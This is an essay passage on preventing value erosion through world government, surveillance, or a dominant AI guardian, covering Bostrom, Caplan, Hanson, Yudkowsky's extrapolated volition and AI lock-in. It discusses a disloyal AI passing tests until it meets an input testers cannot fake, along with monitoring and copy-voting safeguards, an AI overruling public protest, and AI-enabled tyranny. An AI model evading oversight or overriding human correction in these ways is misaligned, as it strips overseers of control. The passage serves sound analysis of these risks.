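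Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world first leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, no dependable mechanism solves global coordination problems, and people and states have a wide range of motives, including, in a few cases, a wish to destroy. Devastation here means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

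His two general remedies address different dangers. If nuclear weapons were easy to make, states would need preventive policing good enough to intercept anyone who started preparing an attack. Such policing would do little against dangers from states themselves, for instance if a new technology let whichever side struck first escape retaliation. Those dangers require global governance strong enough to restrain states. Some dangers require both remedies, because a single state that refused to monitor its citizens could let one person release a pandemic that killed billions.

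Bostrom illustrates what the policing might involve with a "high-tech panopticon". Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software interprets the recordings in real time, and officers investigate anything suspicious. He calculates that if the price fell to about $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1% of world output. He argues that such a system might have to exist before the danger appears, because it would take years to build and the warning might come only hours or days ahead.

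Bostrom concedes that better methods of social control could protect despots from rebellion and help an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone. He also concedes that a world government would be a single point of failure, because a harmful ideology or interest group that captured it might never allow experiments with anything better. Even a surveillance system kept on standby would amount to "turnkey totalitarianism". He suggests requiring several independent parties to consent before such a system can operate, and adds that a careful project begun in calm times might forestall a worse one begun in a panic. He concludes only that the hypothesis gives one reason to strengthen policing and global governance, and that other reasons might outweigh it.

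### From destructive weapons to eroding values

This argument is far removed from value erosion, because Bostrom defines devastation in terms of mass deaths or economic collapse. In his scenario of mindless outsourcers, output soars and nobody has to die violently, so a government watching for devastation would find nothing wrong.

Of the dangers Bostrom describes, the closest match to value erosion is one he illustrates with a much worse version of global warming, in which many people each do something slightly harmful because it pays. Suppose an action saves each person who takes it a fraction *X* of their yearly income, and civilisation is ruined if half the world takes it. Bostrom guesses that an *X* below 1% might tempt that many people. Making people altruistic enough that it took 2% to tempt them would help only if the gain were between 1% and 2%. Value erosion can follow the same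 pattern, since each upload that replaces part of its mind with a bought module gains a little, while the serious loss comes only when most uploads have done so. Moral persuasion would then be a weak defence, and somebody would have to change the incentives.

The argument for intensive policing applies less well to gradual threats to values. Bostrom points out that emissions build up slowly, so governments can penalise polluters afterwards and tolerate a few who escape. Governments could probably handle most of these threats in the same way, by inspecting accounts and collecting taxes. Uploads that copy themselves every few days would be an exception, because the copies of a handful of evaders could soon outnumber everyone else.

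A bigger problem is the lack of agreement about what to suppress. Bostrom wants the police to be able to suppress acts that almost everyone condemns, such as destroying a city. But many people usually want to adopt the practices that erode values, and people disagree about whether those practices do any harm. To suppress them, a world government would have to keep overruling large numbers of its own citizens on a question of value indefinitely. The vulnerable world hypothesis doesn't justify such a power, and the drawbacks Bostrom concedes would count more heavily against it.

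The writer Maxwell Tabarrok rejects even the narrower argument. He says surveillance is only one possible defence against a dangerous technology, and that cheap vaccines or better protective equipment might also defeat an engineered virus. He expects a world state with these powers to crush dissent, hold back any invention that threatened its position, and develop dangerous weapons for its own use. Bostrom's defenders reply that his claim is conditional. Mass surveillance would be necessary *if* a technology devastated civilisation by default and many people could use it, and that condition already assumes that vaccines and protective equipment have failed.

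This reply shows that Bostrom isn't recommending a police state, but it doesn't address Tabarrok's further point that a government able to solve a problem may choose not to. Bostrom writes that effective global governance would make an arms race trivial to solve, since it could forbid states to use the weapons. Yet governments have long been able to abolish farm subsidies that economists consider wasteful, and most have kept them. The importance of a conditional claim also depends on how likely its condition is. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), Hanson wrote that he had yet to see any data series showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage, and he warned that reasoning from unlikely extremes may lead to bad policy.

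### How totalitarian regimes have ended

The economist Bryan Caplan examines the danger of a despotic world government in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008). He asks whether the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century ended because such regimes cannot last, or because of accidents that later ones might avoid. These regimes tried to remake human nature, using an all-embracing ideology, a single party, police terror, and control of the economy and communications. They killed more than 100 million civilians. Hitler's regime lasted less than thirteen years, and the Soviet and Chinese regimes softened after Stalin and Mao died. Ordinary dictatorships, which demand less of their subjects, have lasted much longer.

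Only military defeat removed the Nazis. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home, and his generals wanted a less aggressive foreign policy, so Caplan thinks Hitler could have ruled for life if he had shown more restraint abroad. In the Soviet Union, Nikita Khrushchev won the struggle to succeed Stalin, then killed far fewer people, released most of the slave labourers and let the party admit that Stalin had been a tyrant. The colleagues who removed Khrushchev silenced discussion of Stalin's tyranny, but as they aged, they ran short of reliable veterans of the Stalin years. In 1985 they chose Mikhail Gorbachev, whose moderate reforms escalated, and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. China changed faster. Mao died in 1976, and Deng Xiaoping soon took over and in effect privatised farming.

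Caplan denies that economic failure forced these changes. Stalin and Mao were secure while millions starved, and the reforms began when conditions were comparatively good. The new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth. He thinks the most important reason was that freer and richer countries existed alongside their own. Senior officials were the most likely to see those countries for themselves, and many lost faith in their own system.

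A totalitarian regime with free neighbours can protect its future leaders from this influence by cutting off contact, as North Korea and communist Albania did. But it then cannot borrow foreign ideas, and it may fall so far behind that another country can overthrow it at little risk. A totalitarian world government would have neither problem, because its officials would have no better country to visit and it could stagnate without falling behind other countries. Caplan thinks a world divided among a few totalitarian states, as in George Orwell's *1984*, would also be more stable than the twentieth century was, though one of them might liberalise and make the others look bad.

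His evidence is thin, as he admits, because the collapses across the Soviet bloc were linked and amount to roughly one observation. Khrushchev may also have broken with Stalin less out of envy of the West than because Stalin's terror had threatened senior communists too. Officials of a global tyranny would have the same reason to want gentler rule, which might make the regime less murderous but not necessarily less permanent.

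Better surveillance adds little to Caplan's fears. After Stalin, the Soviet government kept the country afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year, so it needed a way to detect secret sceptics rising through the party far more than it needed better ways to control ordinary people. Brain scans might expose these sceptics, and new drugs might make them docile. Genetic testing could keep people predisposed to critical thinking out of the party, or genetic engineering could prevent them from being born. Life extension would help such a regime most directly, because a leader who never aged would rarely need a successor. Caplan would leave these technologies to individuals and closely scrutinise any government use of them.

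If Caplan is right about surveillance, the global governance in Bostrom's proposal is more dangerous than the policing. But the two may be harder to separate than his argument implies. He had Orwell's two-way televisions in mind, whereas Bostrom's tags could record every conversation an official has. A sceptic who can never speak in private will struggle to find allies, so this kind of surveillance could partly serve the same purpose as a brain scan.

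### Caplan's estimates

Caplan estimates the probability that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last at least a thousand years. He gives one overall figure and four that depend on other developments.

| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| None (all things considered) | 5% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and reproductive freedom prevails | 3% |
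| The same screening exists, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall over the next thousand years | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

These are guesses, as Caplan says, but they can be checked against one another. The case in which the number of countries falls to one contributes 0.25 × P(one country) to the overall risk of 0.05, so P(one country) can be at most 0.05 / 0.25, or 20%. But he also writes in the chapter that a world government seems likely to emerge gradually over a few centuries. If "likely" means even 60%, the overall risk should be at least 0.25 × 0.6, or 15%. At least one of his figures must change, unless he counts the members of a loose world government as separate countries.

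The 250-fold difference between 0.1% and 25% doesn't measure how much unification itself would add to the risk. A world that ends up with one country may have got there through conquest or panic, either of which would make tyranny more likely even without unification.

Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than today's divided world does. Caplan replied that any world government would begin democratically, because no country could keep a decisive new technology to itself long enough to subdue the rest. He worries that the democracy might later fail, with no free country left outside it. He warns that exaggerated fears of catastrophe could lead people to unite the world and so bring about a worse catastrophe.

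### Decay and collective suicide

Hanson objects to world government even if no tyrant ever captures it, because he expects any government without rivals to decay. Large, complicated systems tend to become harder to change as they age, as old software does after years of patches. Where there is competition, newer systems replace them, but a world government would have no rival to replace it.

Evidence of this kind of decay exists, but much of it has other explanations. China, which had no close rival in the fifteenth century, later fell behind the competing states of Europe, but the two regions differed in many other ways. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade, and Caplan attributes such errors partly to people's fear of reporting bad news, but that is a fault of concentrated power and can appear in a young regime. Wasteful farm subsidies survive in countries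 with many rivals, so competition doesn't reliably cure bad policy. When an old empire falls to a younger power, it can be hard to tell whether the empire had grown worse or its rival had merely grown stronger. Nobody has observed a world government, so Hanson's prediction rests on analogy, but the prediction is plausible enough that a world government's constitution should plan for decay.

If Caplan is right that Stalin and Mao were secure while their people starved, a world government could become very bad at its work and still remain in power. It might then stop enforcing its limits on competition while still suppressing anyone who tried to replace it. Competition would erode values, and the bad government would be locked in.

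Hanson's other objection concerns collective suicide. A person whose mood changes every month, and who would die in any month when it turned suicidal, must get through a thousand months in a row to reach the age of 83. A government that could end civilisation would face the same problem over a far longer life. It might do so deliberately, or through some settled delusion that had the same effect. Suppose the yearly chance were 13 in 100,000, about the rate at which individuals take their own lives. The chance of disaster would be only about 1.3% over a century, but over ten thousand years it would be

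1 − (1 − 0.00013)^10,000 ≈ 0.73

or nearly three in four. A government meant to last for millions of years would need a far lower risk, or one that kept falling.

In 1856 and 1857, many of the Xhosa people of southern Africa killed their cattle because of a prophecy, and a terrible famine followed. A minority refused to take part, and the movement did not spread to other peoples. Hanson argues that independent societies contain such disasters because others survive and take over the resources, a protection that a single decision-maker removes.

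The argument works only if each society can destroy no more than itself. If ten countries each have a weapon that could kill everyone, and each has the same small yearly chance of using it, the total risk is about ten times the risk from one. A world government that disarmed the others would make collective suicide less likely. It could also require several bodies to approve an irreversible act, or impose a delay long enough for a mood to pass. These rules would help against sudden madness, but much less against a mistaken belief shared by everyone in authority.

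### Constitutional safeguards with nowhere else to go

Supporters of a world government can answer Caplan and Hanson by proposing a limited one. A federation could leave most decisions to its regions, divide the remaining powers, protect individual rights and let people move freely. The Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, considers several of these safeguards in an essay against world government and doubts that they would hold.

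The essay cites the United States, Canada and Australia, where central governments have gained power over time, especially in crises. A world federation would have no foreign wars, a common reason for centralising, but it would still face pandemics, financial crises and secessions. To stop value erosion, it would also need authority over whatever made some regions grow faster than others. Caplan argues that a world environmental agency would similarly end up running much of its members' domestic policy, because environmental rules affect the whole economy. A government that taxed growth or limited the copying of minds would intervene at least as deeply.

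Comparisons between regions could partly replace today's comparisons between countries. If one region governed itself better, officials elsewhere would see the results and could copy its policies. This partly answers Hanson's worry about decay. It helps less with Caplan's, since a totalitarian central government would have strong reasons to prevent such comparisons.

Rights and courts depend even more on independence. Bostrom's proposal to require several parties to approve any use of surveillance would be a real obstacle to a tyrant, particularly if each party held part of a cryptographic key. But over time a world government might appoint or pay all of them, and none could take its key beyond the government's reach. Elections are another check, but according to the Cato Institute essay they would probably work badly on this scale, because a person with one vote among billions has almost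 no reason to study how the world is governed.

The essay gives most weight to exit, meaning people's ability to move to a better-governed place. Their choice of where to live changes their lives, so they have good reason to inform themselves. A world government might increase this freedom by removing national barriers to migration. But moving between regions puts pressure only on regional governments, and nobody could escape a bad global law by moving. A world government could also restrict movement within its territory, as communist regimes did when they limited moves from the countryside to the city.

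To show how the danger accumulates, the essay supposes that a democratic world government has a 1% chance of becoming a dictatorship each year. The risk over a century would then be about 63%. The essay gives it as 37%, which is the chance that democracy survives (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37).

Countries often recover from dictatorship, however, so the chance of recovery matters as much as the chance of failure. Let *p* be the yearly chance that a democratic world government becomes a dictatorship, and *r* the yearly chance that the dictatorship ends and democracy returns. If both stay constant, the share of time spent under dictatorship approaches

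*p* / (*p* + *r*)

With invented figures of *p* = 1% and *r* = 2%, the share is a third. If losing all outside examples and outside help cuts *r* to 0.1%, the share rises to 91%. If an excellent constitution also cut *p* to 0.1%, the share would fall to half. If *r* is zero, the share approaches 100% however small *p* is, and the constitution only delays that outcome, which would take about a thousand years on average to arrive at 0.1% a year. Constitutional safeguards mostly lower *p*. Caplan argues that a world government would lower *r*, and it might lower *r* by much more than the safeguards lower *p*.

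A right of secession would protect *r* directly. Any region could leave when the central government turned bad, which would restore the outside world that Caplan wants to preserve. But a region could also leave to escape the limits on competition, and then outgrow the regions that kept them. The federation could allow secession only to regions that promised to keep those limits, but it would have to inspect them and be ready to use force if they broke that promise. Regions that seceded would therefore be free of most federal laws but still subject to federal policing.

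## An AI system entrusted with enforcing values

Any government run by people depends on officials who grow old, quarrel and sometimes lose faith in the system they serve. Some writers would therefore have an AI restrain competition instead. Scott Alexander, a blogger, made the best-known case for this in a 2014 essay that calls destructive competition Moloch, after the ancient god of child sacrifice.

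The traps Alexander describes combine value erosion with negative-sum competition, because everyone gives up something of value to get ahead and nobody ends up ahead. He thinks four things have kept this from going further. Spare resources let people be inefficient for a while. Bodies have limits, so even a slave-owner who cares only about output must let slaves eat and sleep. Companies and politicians compete partly by pleasing customers and voters. People can also coordinate through governments, customs, guilds and religions.

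Technology could weaken all of these. A coffee plantation has to offer tolerable wages or nobody will work there, but once a robot can pick the coffee more cheaply, the plantation's owners no longer need to care what the workers want. Bostrom warns that minds that copy themselves would soon use up any spare resources. Propaganda may improve faster than voters learn to resist it. Coordination would remain, but it works only if the people coordinating hold most of the force.

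Alexander writes that "the opposite of a trap is a garden", where a single gardener decides what grows. He accepts that a human gardener could turn out to be Stalin. Like Bostrom, he concludes that only a power without rivals could end the traps, and he thinks that power would have to be a superintelligence. An AI that could design better AIs might improve so fast that it outpaced every rival and could suppress competition permanently. If it also had human values, art, love and philosophy could survive without helping anyone compete.

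The plan depends on one AI system getting far ahead of the others. If several improved at about the same pace, Alexander would expect a disaster. He also describes an absolute monarch as someone who has permanently won every competition, but readers objected that no monarch ever has. Kings must keep generals and tax collectors loyal, and they do terrible things to achieve that. This is a good objection to monarchy, but it has less force against an AI that could run its army and offices with copies of itself. An AI with bad values would also be much harder to remove than a bad king, because it wouldn't need people to cooperate.

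### Acting on what people would want

Someone still has to decide which human values the gardener should have. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) suggested a way to avoid writing them down. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B, because he would ask for that box if he knew where the diamond was.

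Coherent extrapolated volition applies this idea to everyone and to much harder questions. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. It would then act where these extrapolated wishes largely agreed. This differs from a majority vote because a strong and settled preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60%.

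According to Yudkowsky, an extrapolation is less trustworthy if it is unpredictable, if it contradicts itself (as with someone who will complain whether or not they get a banana), or if it is so distant from the present person that no explanation would make sense to them. He wanted distant extrapolations to have more power to forbid than to command. Suppose our remote future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive can follow. That would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but a decent reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

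The proposal was meant to avoid locking in the values of 2004, or those of the programmers. Yudkowsky complained that other people drew up lists of moral principles for AIs without asking what would happen if the lists were wrong. Slavery once seemed normal to many people, and some ordinary practice of today may horrify our descendants. If the AI can predict that horror, it should take it into account now. The extrapolation is also only an "initial dynamic", a process that first works out what people would want to replace it with. They might want a legislature, a different AI or no AI at all. If human wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate, the system should shut down safely.

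He also considered giving each person an AI that followed only that person's volition. He rejected this as a starting point because people acting only through their individual wishes could never change the rules governing how they affect one another. Any mistake in those rules would be permanent, whereas a collective process could still choose to give each person their own AI later.

Two days after first drafting the proposal, Yudkowsky decided that its rules for weighing agreement had the same fault. If changing any rule requires a compromise, the requirement to compromise is almost impossible to remove. He turned these rules into optional features that people might choose later. This makes the process easier to correct, but also removes the guarantee that future selves we can't comprehend would have more power to forbid things than to command them.

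He was unsure whether a human "Last Judge" should first look at the future the AI planned to bring about and answer only yes or no. Many American abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from the interracial marriages of 2000. A judge who approved only of what looks right today would likewise lock in today's values, but without a judge everyone would have to trust the extrapolation.

The same difficulty would continue after the AI was running. Yudkowsky thinks that, between humans, Fred's decision should stand if he has heard the argument and still disagrees. He does not apply this rule to an AI, because it may know that Fred will bitterly regret his choice. He expects direct voting to take over as people become wiser. Until then, corrections have to pass through the AI's model of what people would want. If that model is badly wrong and the AI is confident in it, the AI may treat public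 protest as the sort of mistake it exists to overrule.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, recommends against trying it with the first advanced AI anyone builds. That AI should do a limited task, and the more ambitious project could follow by prior agreement among rival groups. Two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron can still agree on the experiments that would settle it. Similarly, people with different moral views might agree to extrapolate everyone's wishes, although Arbital concedes that this is easier before anyone has seen the result.

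### When different idealisations give different answers

The comparison with physics assumes that there is a fact for the method to find. An electron has the same mass whichever experiment scientists use to measure it. Carlsmith is otherwise sympathetic to the idea that values depend on what an idealised self would want, but he doubts that there is always a comparable fact about a person's values.

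If people were like the imaginary paperclip-making AI, with a goal written down in one place, idealising them would be easy. We could add knowledge and intelligence and check that the goal stayed the same. But human beliefs, desires and habits of thought are tangled together. Idealisation has to turn them into a consistent set of values, and nobody has an independent right answer to check the result against.

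Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or bad logic but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who hears about it might regard it as brainwashing, but after reading it would think it had revealed a better way to live. Asking what the altruist would want if they knew more doesn't settle whether they should read the novel. In another example, a version of Carlsmith with a brain the size of a galaxy wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light. It can't explain why, and it tells him that creating happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith would agree if he became this being, but the same could be true of many different beings he might become.

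People could choose the procedure they trust most today, but their present attitudes conflict, and idealisation was meant partly to resolve that conflict. They could leave the choice to their idealised selves, but they would need a procedure for producing those selves. Carlsmith concludes that people must decide for themselves how much authority to give such hypothetical beings. Yudkowsky had already admitted that different starting definitions might settle into different final ones, each best by its own standard. He was content with this as long as people ended up somewhere good to live, but whether they had might depend on which definition was used to judge the result.

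This is much less troubling where every reasonable procedure gives the same answer. Nearly everyone would, on reflection, object to being turned into paperclips, and Arbital recommends acting on agreements like that while leaving personal choices, such as pizza toppings, to each person. An AI that enforced only such agreements could probably stop the worst forms of erosion, such as agents that consume galaxies for the sake of growth. The agreements might not settle what it should do about an uploaded person who replaces one mental faculty after another with bought modules, because people disagree about what is lost, and their idealised selves might too.

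If extrapolation produced no agreement, the designers would have to try another definition. Arbital warns against doing this repeatedly, because the definition that finally passed might be the one whose flaws nobody could see.

A flaw of this kind turned up in one way of combining people's wishes. Representatives of different views bargain over the future, and if they fail to agree, one of them, picked at random, becomes dictator. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with seeing what is wrong with this. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that this hell would be 100 times as bad as a heaven would be good. If a heaven is worth 1 and an empty future is worth 0, then everyone else's expected value if the talks fail is

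0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

This is slightly worse than an empty future, so the 1% can demand the entire future in return for doing no harm, and the others are better off accepting. A rule about failed negotiations would have given everything to the cruellest people. Yudkowsky takes this as a reason not to start from that rule, and adds that humans of ordinary intelligence probably should not attempt the project anyway.

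### How an AI-run institution could avoid drifting

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AI would make it possible to build an institution that pursued almost any set of values, wisely chosen or not, for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They assume AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, but they don't assume superintelligence.

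The founders would first have to record their values in enough detail to cover situations they had never imagined. A written text does this badly, since nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of a new technology. If the founders could upload their minds, later generations could question the uploads. Otherwise, the founders could spend a long time discussing difficult cases with an AI and store that AI to interpret their wishes.

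The institution would then protect the stored mind from damage. This is fairly easy with digital data, because a computer can hold many copies and correct any digit where a few copies differ from the rest. The chance that random faults spoil most of the copies falls exponentially as the number of copies rises. Computers can protect a calculation in the same way, by running each step on several machines and passing on the most common result. A calculation of *w* operations then takes roughly *w* log *w* operations, which is feasible even when *w* is huge. Keeping copies far apart also protects them from earthquakes and meteorites.

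Even a perfectly preserved mind can change once it is running. It has to learn about the world to be useful, and in humans, learning sometimes alters values. The three authors can't rule this out for AI, so they suggest ways for an institution to stay stable even if the values of its individual systems sometimes drift.

For an important decision, the system could start a fresh copy of the original mind and tell it only what it needed to know. It would be better to start several copies, give them the evidence in different orders and let them argue. If their verdicts depended on the order, something other than the evidence would be influencing them. AI systems that did routine work could periodically return to a tested state. Those that needed long experience, such as engineers, could work under copies that had spent much less time on the problem and would have to approve each design. A fresh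 copy might not follow all the engineering, but it could often recognise a plan that broke a rule the founders never wanted broken.

The institution would also test its systems in simulated crises. A disloyal AI might behave well until it saw something that the testers could not fake, such as the factors of an enormous number. To guard against this, supervisors could watch closely whenever an unprecedented input appeared and use tools that read the AI's internal computations. It is uncertain whether such tools will be good enough, but the paper's view is that they probably will be if the institution is willing to choose AI systems partly for how easily their computations can be read.

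Some arguments might change the values of even fresh copies. A sufficiently fearful institution could train simple filters to recognise these arguments and keep them from everyone else. It could also stop philosophical inquiry or halt technological progress. This would make it very stable, but it might suppress an argument that showed the founders were wrong. The paper also points out that resetting and testing the AI systems raises a moral problem, because they might be able to suffer. If so, an institution founded to protect conscious life could mistreat a great many conscious beings.

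Outside threats look easier to handle. One estimate puts the chance of natural disasters destroying humanity or its civilisation this century at about 1 in 10,000. At that rate, humanity would have about a 37% chance of getting through a million years. Most of the danger comes from eruptions and impacts that throw up enough dust to block the sun and kill crops, but AI systems with nuclear power would need neither sunlight nor crops.

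The institution would still have to stop human or AI challengers from building weapons of mass destruction, raising a rival power or leaving to settle space beyond its reach. At the extreme, it could assign one loyal AI to watch each person at all times. At 2022 prices, computing power that might match a human brain rented for about $10 an hour, or $87,600 a year, several times world output per person. The authors report that the price of computation has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. If it fell tenfold per decade, watching each person would cost about $880 a year after twenty years. The authors suspect that much lighter surveillance would be enough.

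### Eleven copies and a vote

Majority voting shows both how strong these protections could be and how they might fail. The following example uses invented figures. Suppose an institution consults eleven copies of its founding mind, each of which has a 10% chance of drifting far enough to give the wrong answer. If they drift independently, the chance that at least six are wrong is

P(6 or more wrong) = Σ C(11, *k*) × 0.1^*k* × 0.9^(11−*k*), for *k* = 6 to 11

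where C(11, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* copies out of eleven. This comes to about 0.0003, or 0.03%, so a vote by rather unreliable minds is wrong only about once in 3,400 decisions.

That is still too often for an institution meant to last. Over 10,000 such decisions, the chance of at least one wrong majority is about 95%. But extra copies are easy to add, and with fifty-one of them, the chance of a wrong majority falls to about 2 in 10 trillion per decision. A bad verdict also need not affect the next one if the institution returns to the original mind each time. But if a verdict changes the stored original, every later copy would inherit the change.

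Now suppose there is also a 1% chance that something misleads every copy at once, such as a persuasive bad argument or a flaw in the original mind. With eleven copies, the chance of a wrong verdict rises from 0.03% to about 1.03%. With fifty-one copies it is 1%, and adding more copies doesn't lower it further. If an argument gave each copy a 60% chance of error, voting would make things worse, because a majority of eleven would be wrong about 75% of the time.

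Shared causes of error are a serious worry here because the voters are copies of one mind. Presenting the evidence in different ways helps only with mistakes that depend on the presentation. If the founders were mistaken, all the copies would be too, and the vote would preserve the error.

### What the argument assumes

The three authors are confident about storage and defending the institution once it is dominant, but less confident about giving AI systems the intended values and preventing drift. They think stability for millions of years on Earth is especially likely to be feasible because it is compatible with complete stagnation. They think stability for a trillion years is more likely than not, leaving aside encounters with aliens, and would put the chance at 20% or more.

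These estimates concern what would be possible, not what will happen. Perhaps hardly anyone would want an institution they could not later change. If all institutions that reflected on morality reached similar conclusions, only those that refused to reflect could keep arbitrary values.

The argument also assumes that people can solve the alignment problem, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend. According to the argument, solving a fairly easy version should be enough. The AI only has to be about as capable as a human, with values close to the founders'. It can also be slow and expensive, because a dominant institution could forbid less trustworthy competitors. This last point is somewhat circular, because the institution might first have to win a race for dominance against rivals using faster, less reliable AI.

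Nobody has yet solved the alignment problem. In *Liberalism Forever*, an August 2026 defence of markets and democracy, Goldstein and Salib still plan for the possibility that AI agents will have goals of their own. Failure to align AI systems might also close human politics to change. *AGI and Lock-in* predicts that misaligned systems would then probably rule the world, so the future could end up with values that no human had chosen.

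### Protecting a democracy or a dictator

This machinery works the same way whether the values are good or bad. The paper's examples of goals that an AI could preserve include making civilisation's decisions democratically, banning certain weapons, revering a particular religion and doing whatever some chosen group of people would have wanted. A loyalty test compares an AI's behaviour with the founders' instructions, so it works just as well if the founders are tyrants.

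In a democracy, AI guards could make a coup impossible while leaving citizens free to vote for almost any other change. The guards would need instructions on who counts as a citizen, particularly if minds can copy themselves, and on how people could amend those instructions. Amendment would have to be easy enough that an early mistake about the electorate wouldn't be permanent, but hard enough that a temporary majority couldn't use it to end democracy.

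A dictator would gain even more, because AI would remove several of the things that have brought dictators down. An army of aligned machines would not mutiny or lose its nerve. AI officials would not envy life in freer countries, as Caplan thinks some Soviet leaders did. A stored copy of the dictator's mind could settle new questions after his death, so he would not need a successor who might turn out to be another Gorbachev. An analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would last only four years longer if nobody aged. If so, ending old age would not be enough to make dictatorships permanent, and automating the army might matter more.

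### Where a dominant institution would come from

Goldstein and Salib object that this argument assumes an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance, which no institution in history has had. They think the most important question about lock-in is whether and how such an institution could emerge. Elections, separated powers and individual rights exist partly to prevent that, and Goldstein and Salib see no obvious way for one to emerge if advanced AI appears in liberal democracies.

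*AGI and Lock-in* suggests that groups with different values could agree on a compromise, build AI systems that want to carry it out, and give those systems the power to enforce it. Goldstein and Salib reply that people can already bind themselves through contracts and laws for as long as they choose. It is unclear why they would want a bargain that nobody could ever revise.

This is a good reason to doubt that many groups would knowingly create a permanent ruler, but they might create one without ever deciding that it should be permanent. An institution stable enough to last a few decades could use that time to make itself last a few centuries. Leaders might also want that stability for ordinary reasons. If AI compressed generations of wars and inventions into a few years, people might accept drastic central control just to live out their lives in safety.

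The reply also does little to prevent a seizure of power. Elections and courts restrain leaders partly because soldiers and officials can refuse unlawful orders, and a leader who replaced these people with obedient machines would not need their consent. Goldstein and Salib answer that AI agents might have their own goals and so come into conflict with leaders, much as human citizens do. That could obstruct a dictator, but relying on it would be odd, because the same systems could also defy an elected government.

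The historical record is also weaker evidence than it looks. As the three authors observe, a world government has only recently become technologically feasible, so its absence so far doesn't show that none will appear. They think values might stabilise by default even without one if technology stopped advancing, people stopped dying and anyone could cheaply align AI with any goal. Several powers could then each keep their own values indefinitely, as long as no set of values gave its holders a competitive advantage.

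Goldstein and Salib's objection weakens Alexander's proposal at least as much as it weakens the fear of lock-in, because his gardener would itself be a dominant institution. If no such institution is likely to arise, an AI tyranny is less likely, but so is an AI strong enough to end destructive competition. Anyone who wants the gardener must therefore explain how it could become dominant in a way that a tyrant could not use equally well.

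## The long reflection

A world government or an AI guardian needs some idea from the start of what it should protect. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill would put off that decision. They propose a long reflection, a safe period in which humanity works out what is valuable before taking steps it cannot undo.

Ord's *The Precipice* proposes that humanity first reach "existential security", where the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin its long-term prospects is low and stays low. People would then reflect on which future would be best before committing to it, perhaps by settling other galaxies. MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) likewise recommends postponing irreversible changes until people's moral views have matured enough to justify confidence in the direction they choose.

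The case for waiting starts from how often confident people have been wrong about morality. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects early interviews in which MacAskill discussed the idea. One of his examples is Aristotle, who devoted himself to ethics and still defended slavery, on the grounds that some people could not have good things in life without it. The essay *For A Deep Reflection* argues that if people had settled space a few hundred years ago, they might have taken slavery with them, and that people settling it today might take factory farming.

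The same essay gives an example of how much could depend on fairly abstract questions. Totalism, a theory in population ethics, measures the value of a population by adding up everyone's welfare. Critical-level theories subtract a fixed threshold from each person's welfare before adding. Suppose the threshold is 1 and a civilisation creates a trillion minds with a welfare of 0.5 each. Under totalism, this is worth plus half a trillion, but under the critical-level theory it is worth minus half a trillion, so it would have been better to create nobody.

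### How long, and what has to wait

The EA Forum entry *Long reflection* lists proposed durations that differ by a factor of thousands. Ord guesses that the reflection should last centuries or more, and MacAskill writes in his book of many centuries. The Global Priorities Institute, a research centre in Oxford, suggested perhaps tens of thousands of years. In 2018 MacAskill imagined ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, and in another interview he said perhaps a million years.

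MacAskill defends the longer figures by comparing civilisation to a person who ought to think for a while before choosing a career. If civilisation may last a billion years, 10,000 years is 0.001% of that, or about seven hours of an eighty-year life. Christiano, who named the strategy-stealing assumption, estimates that each year of delay loses roughly a billionth of the future's value. At that rate, even a million years of delay would lose only 0.1%.

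The risk of dying out while waiting is more serious. A 99% chance of surviving 10,000 years requires a yearly extinction risk of no more than about one in a million, and the same chance of surviving a million years requires about one in 100 million. *AGI and Lock-in* estimates the risk from natural disasters at about 1 in 10,000 per century, which is already one in a million per year. The million-year version would therefore require civilisation to cut natural risk at least a hundredfold, and further if it creates dangers of its own.

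Ord writes that life and progress in most areas would continue during the long reflection. He compares it to the Renaissance, which lasted for centuries and spanned many fields. People could act boldly before they finished reflecting, but they would need enough confidence in the broad shape of their goal before each act that could lock in a large part of the future. His examples of such acts include genetically improving human biology and letting people adopt a great variety of new biological forms. Settling other galaxies could wait longer, since the journey would take millions of years anyway.

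In his 2018 version, MacAskill ruled out settling other star systems for the whole period but welcomed changes that look good on almost any moral view, such as greater intelligence, more empathy and better knowledge of the world. AI systems could do moral philosophy, offer arguments and perhaps create new kinds of moral experience. People would keep the final judgement, or hand it over very gradually. MacAskill said it would be reckless to tell such systems to work out what is right and then do it.

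Some commitments would have to be made at the start of the long reflection. One is a firm decision to avoid extinction, which is itself a small lock-in, but Ord accepts it because it prevents a much larger one. He suggests making the decision very hard to overturn, like a constitution, but not strictly impossible. People could require a long delay or a large supermajority before any drastic action. Ord would leave open even deliberate human extinction, in the unlikely event that our descendants found it was for the best.

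### Who would be doing the reflecting

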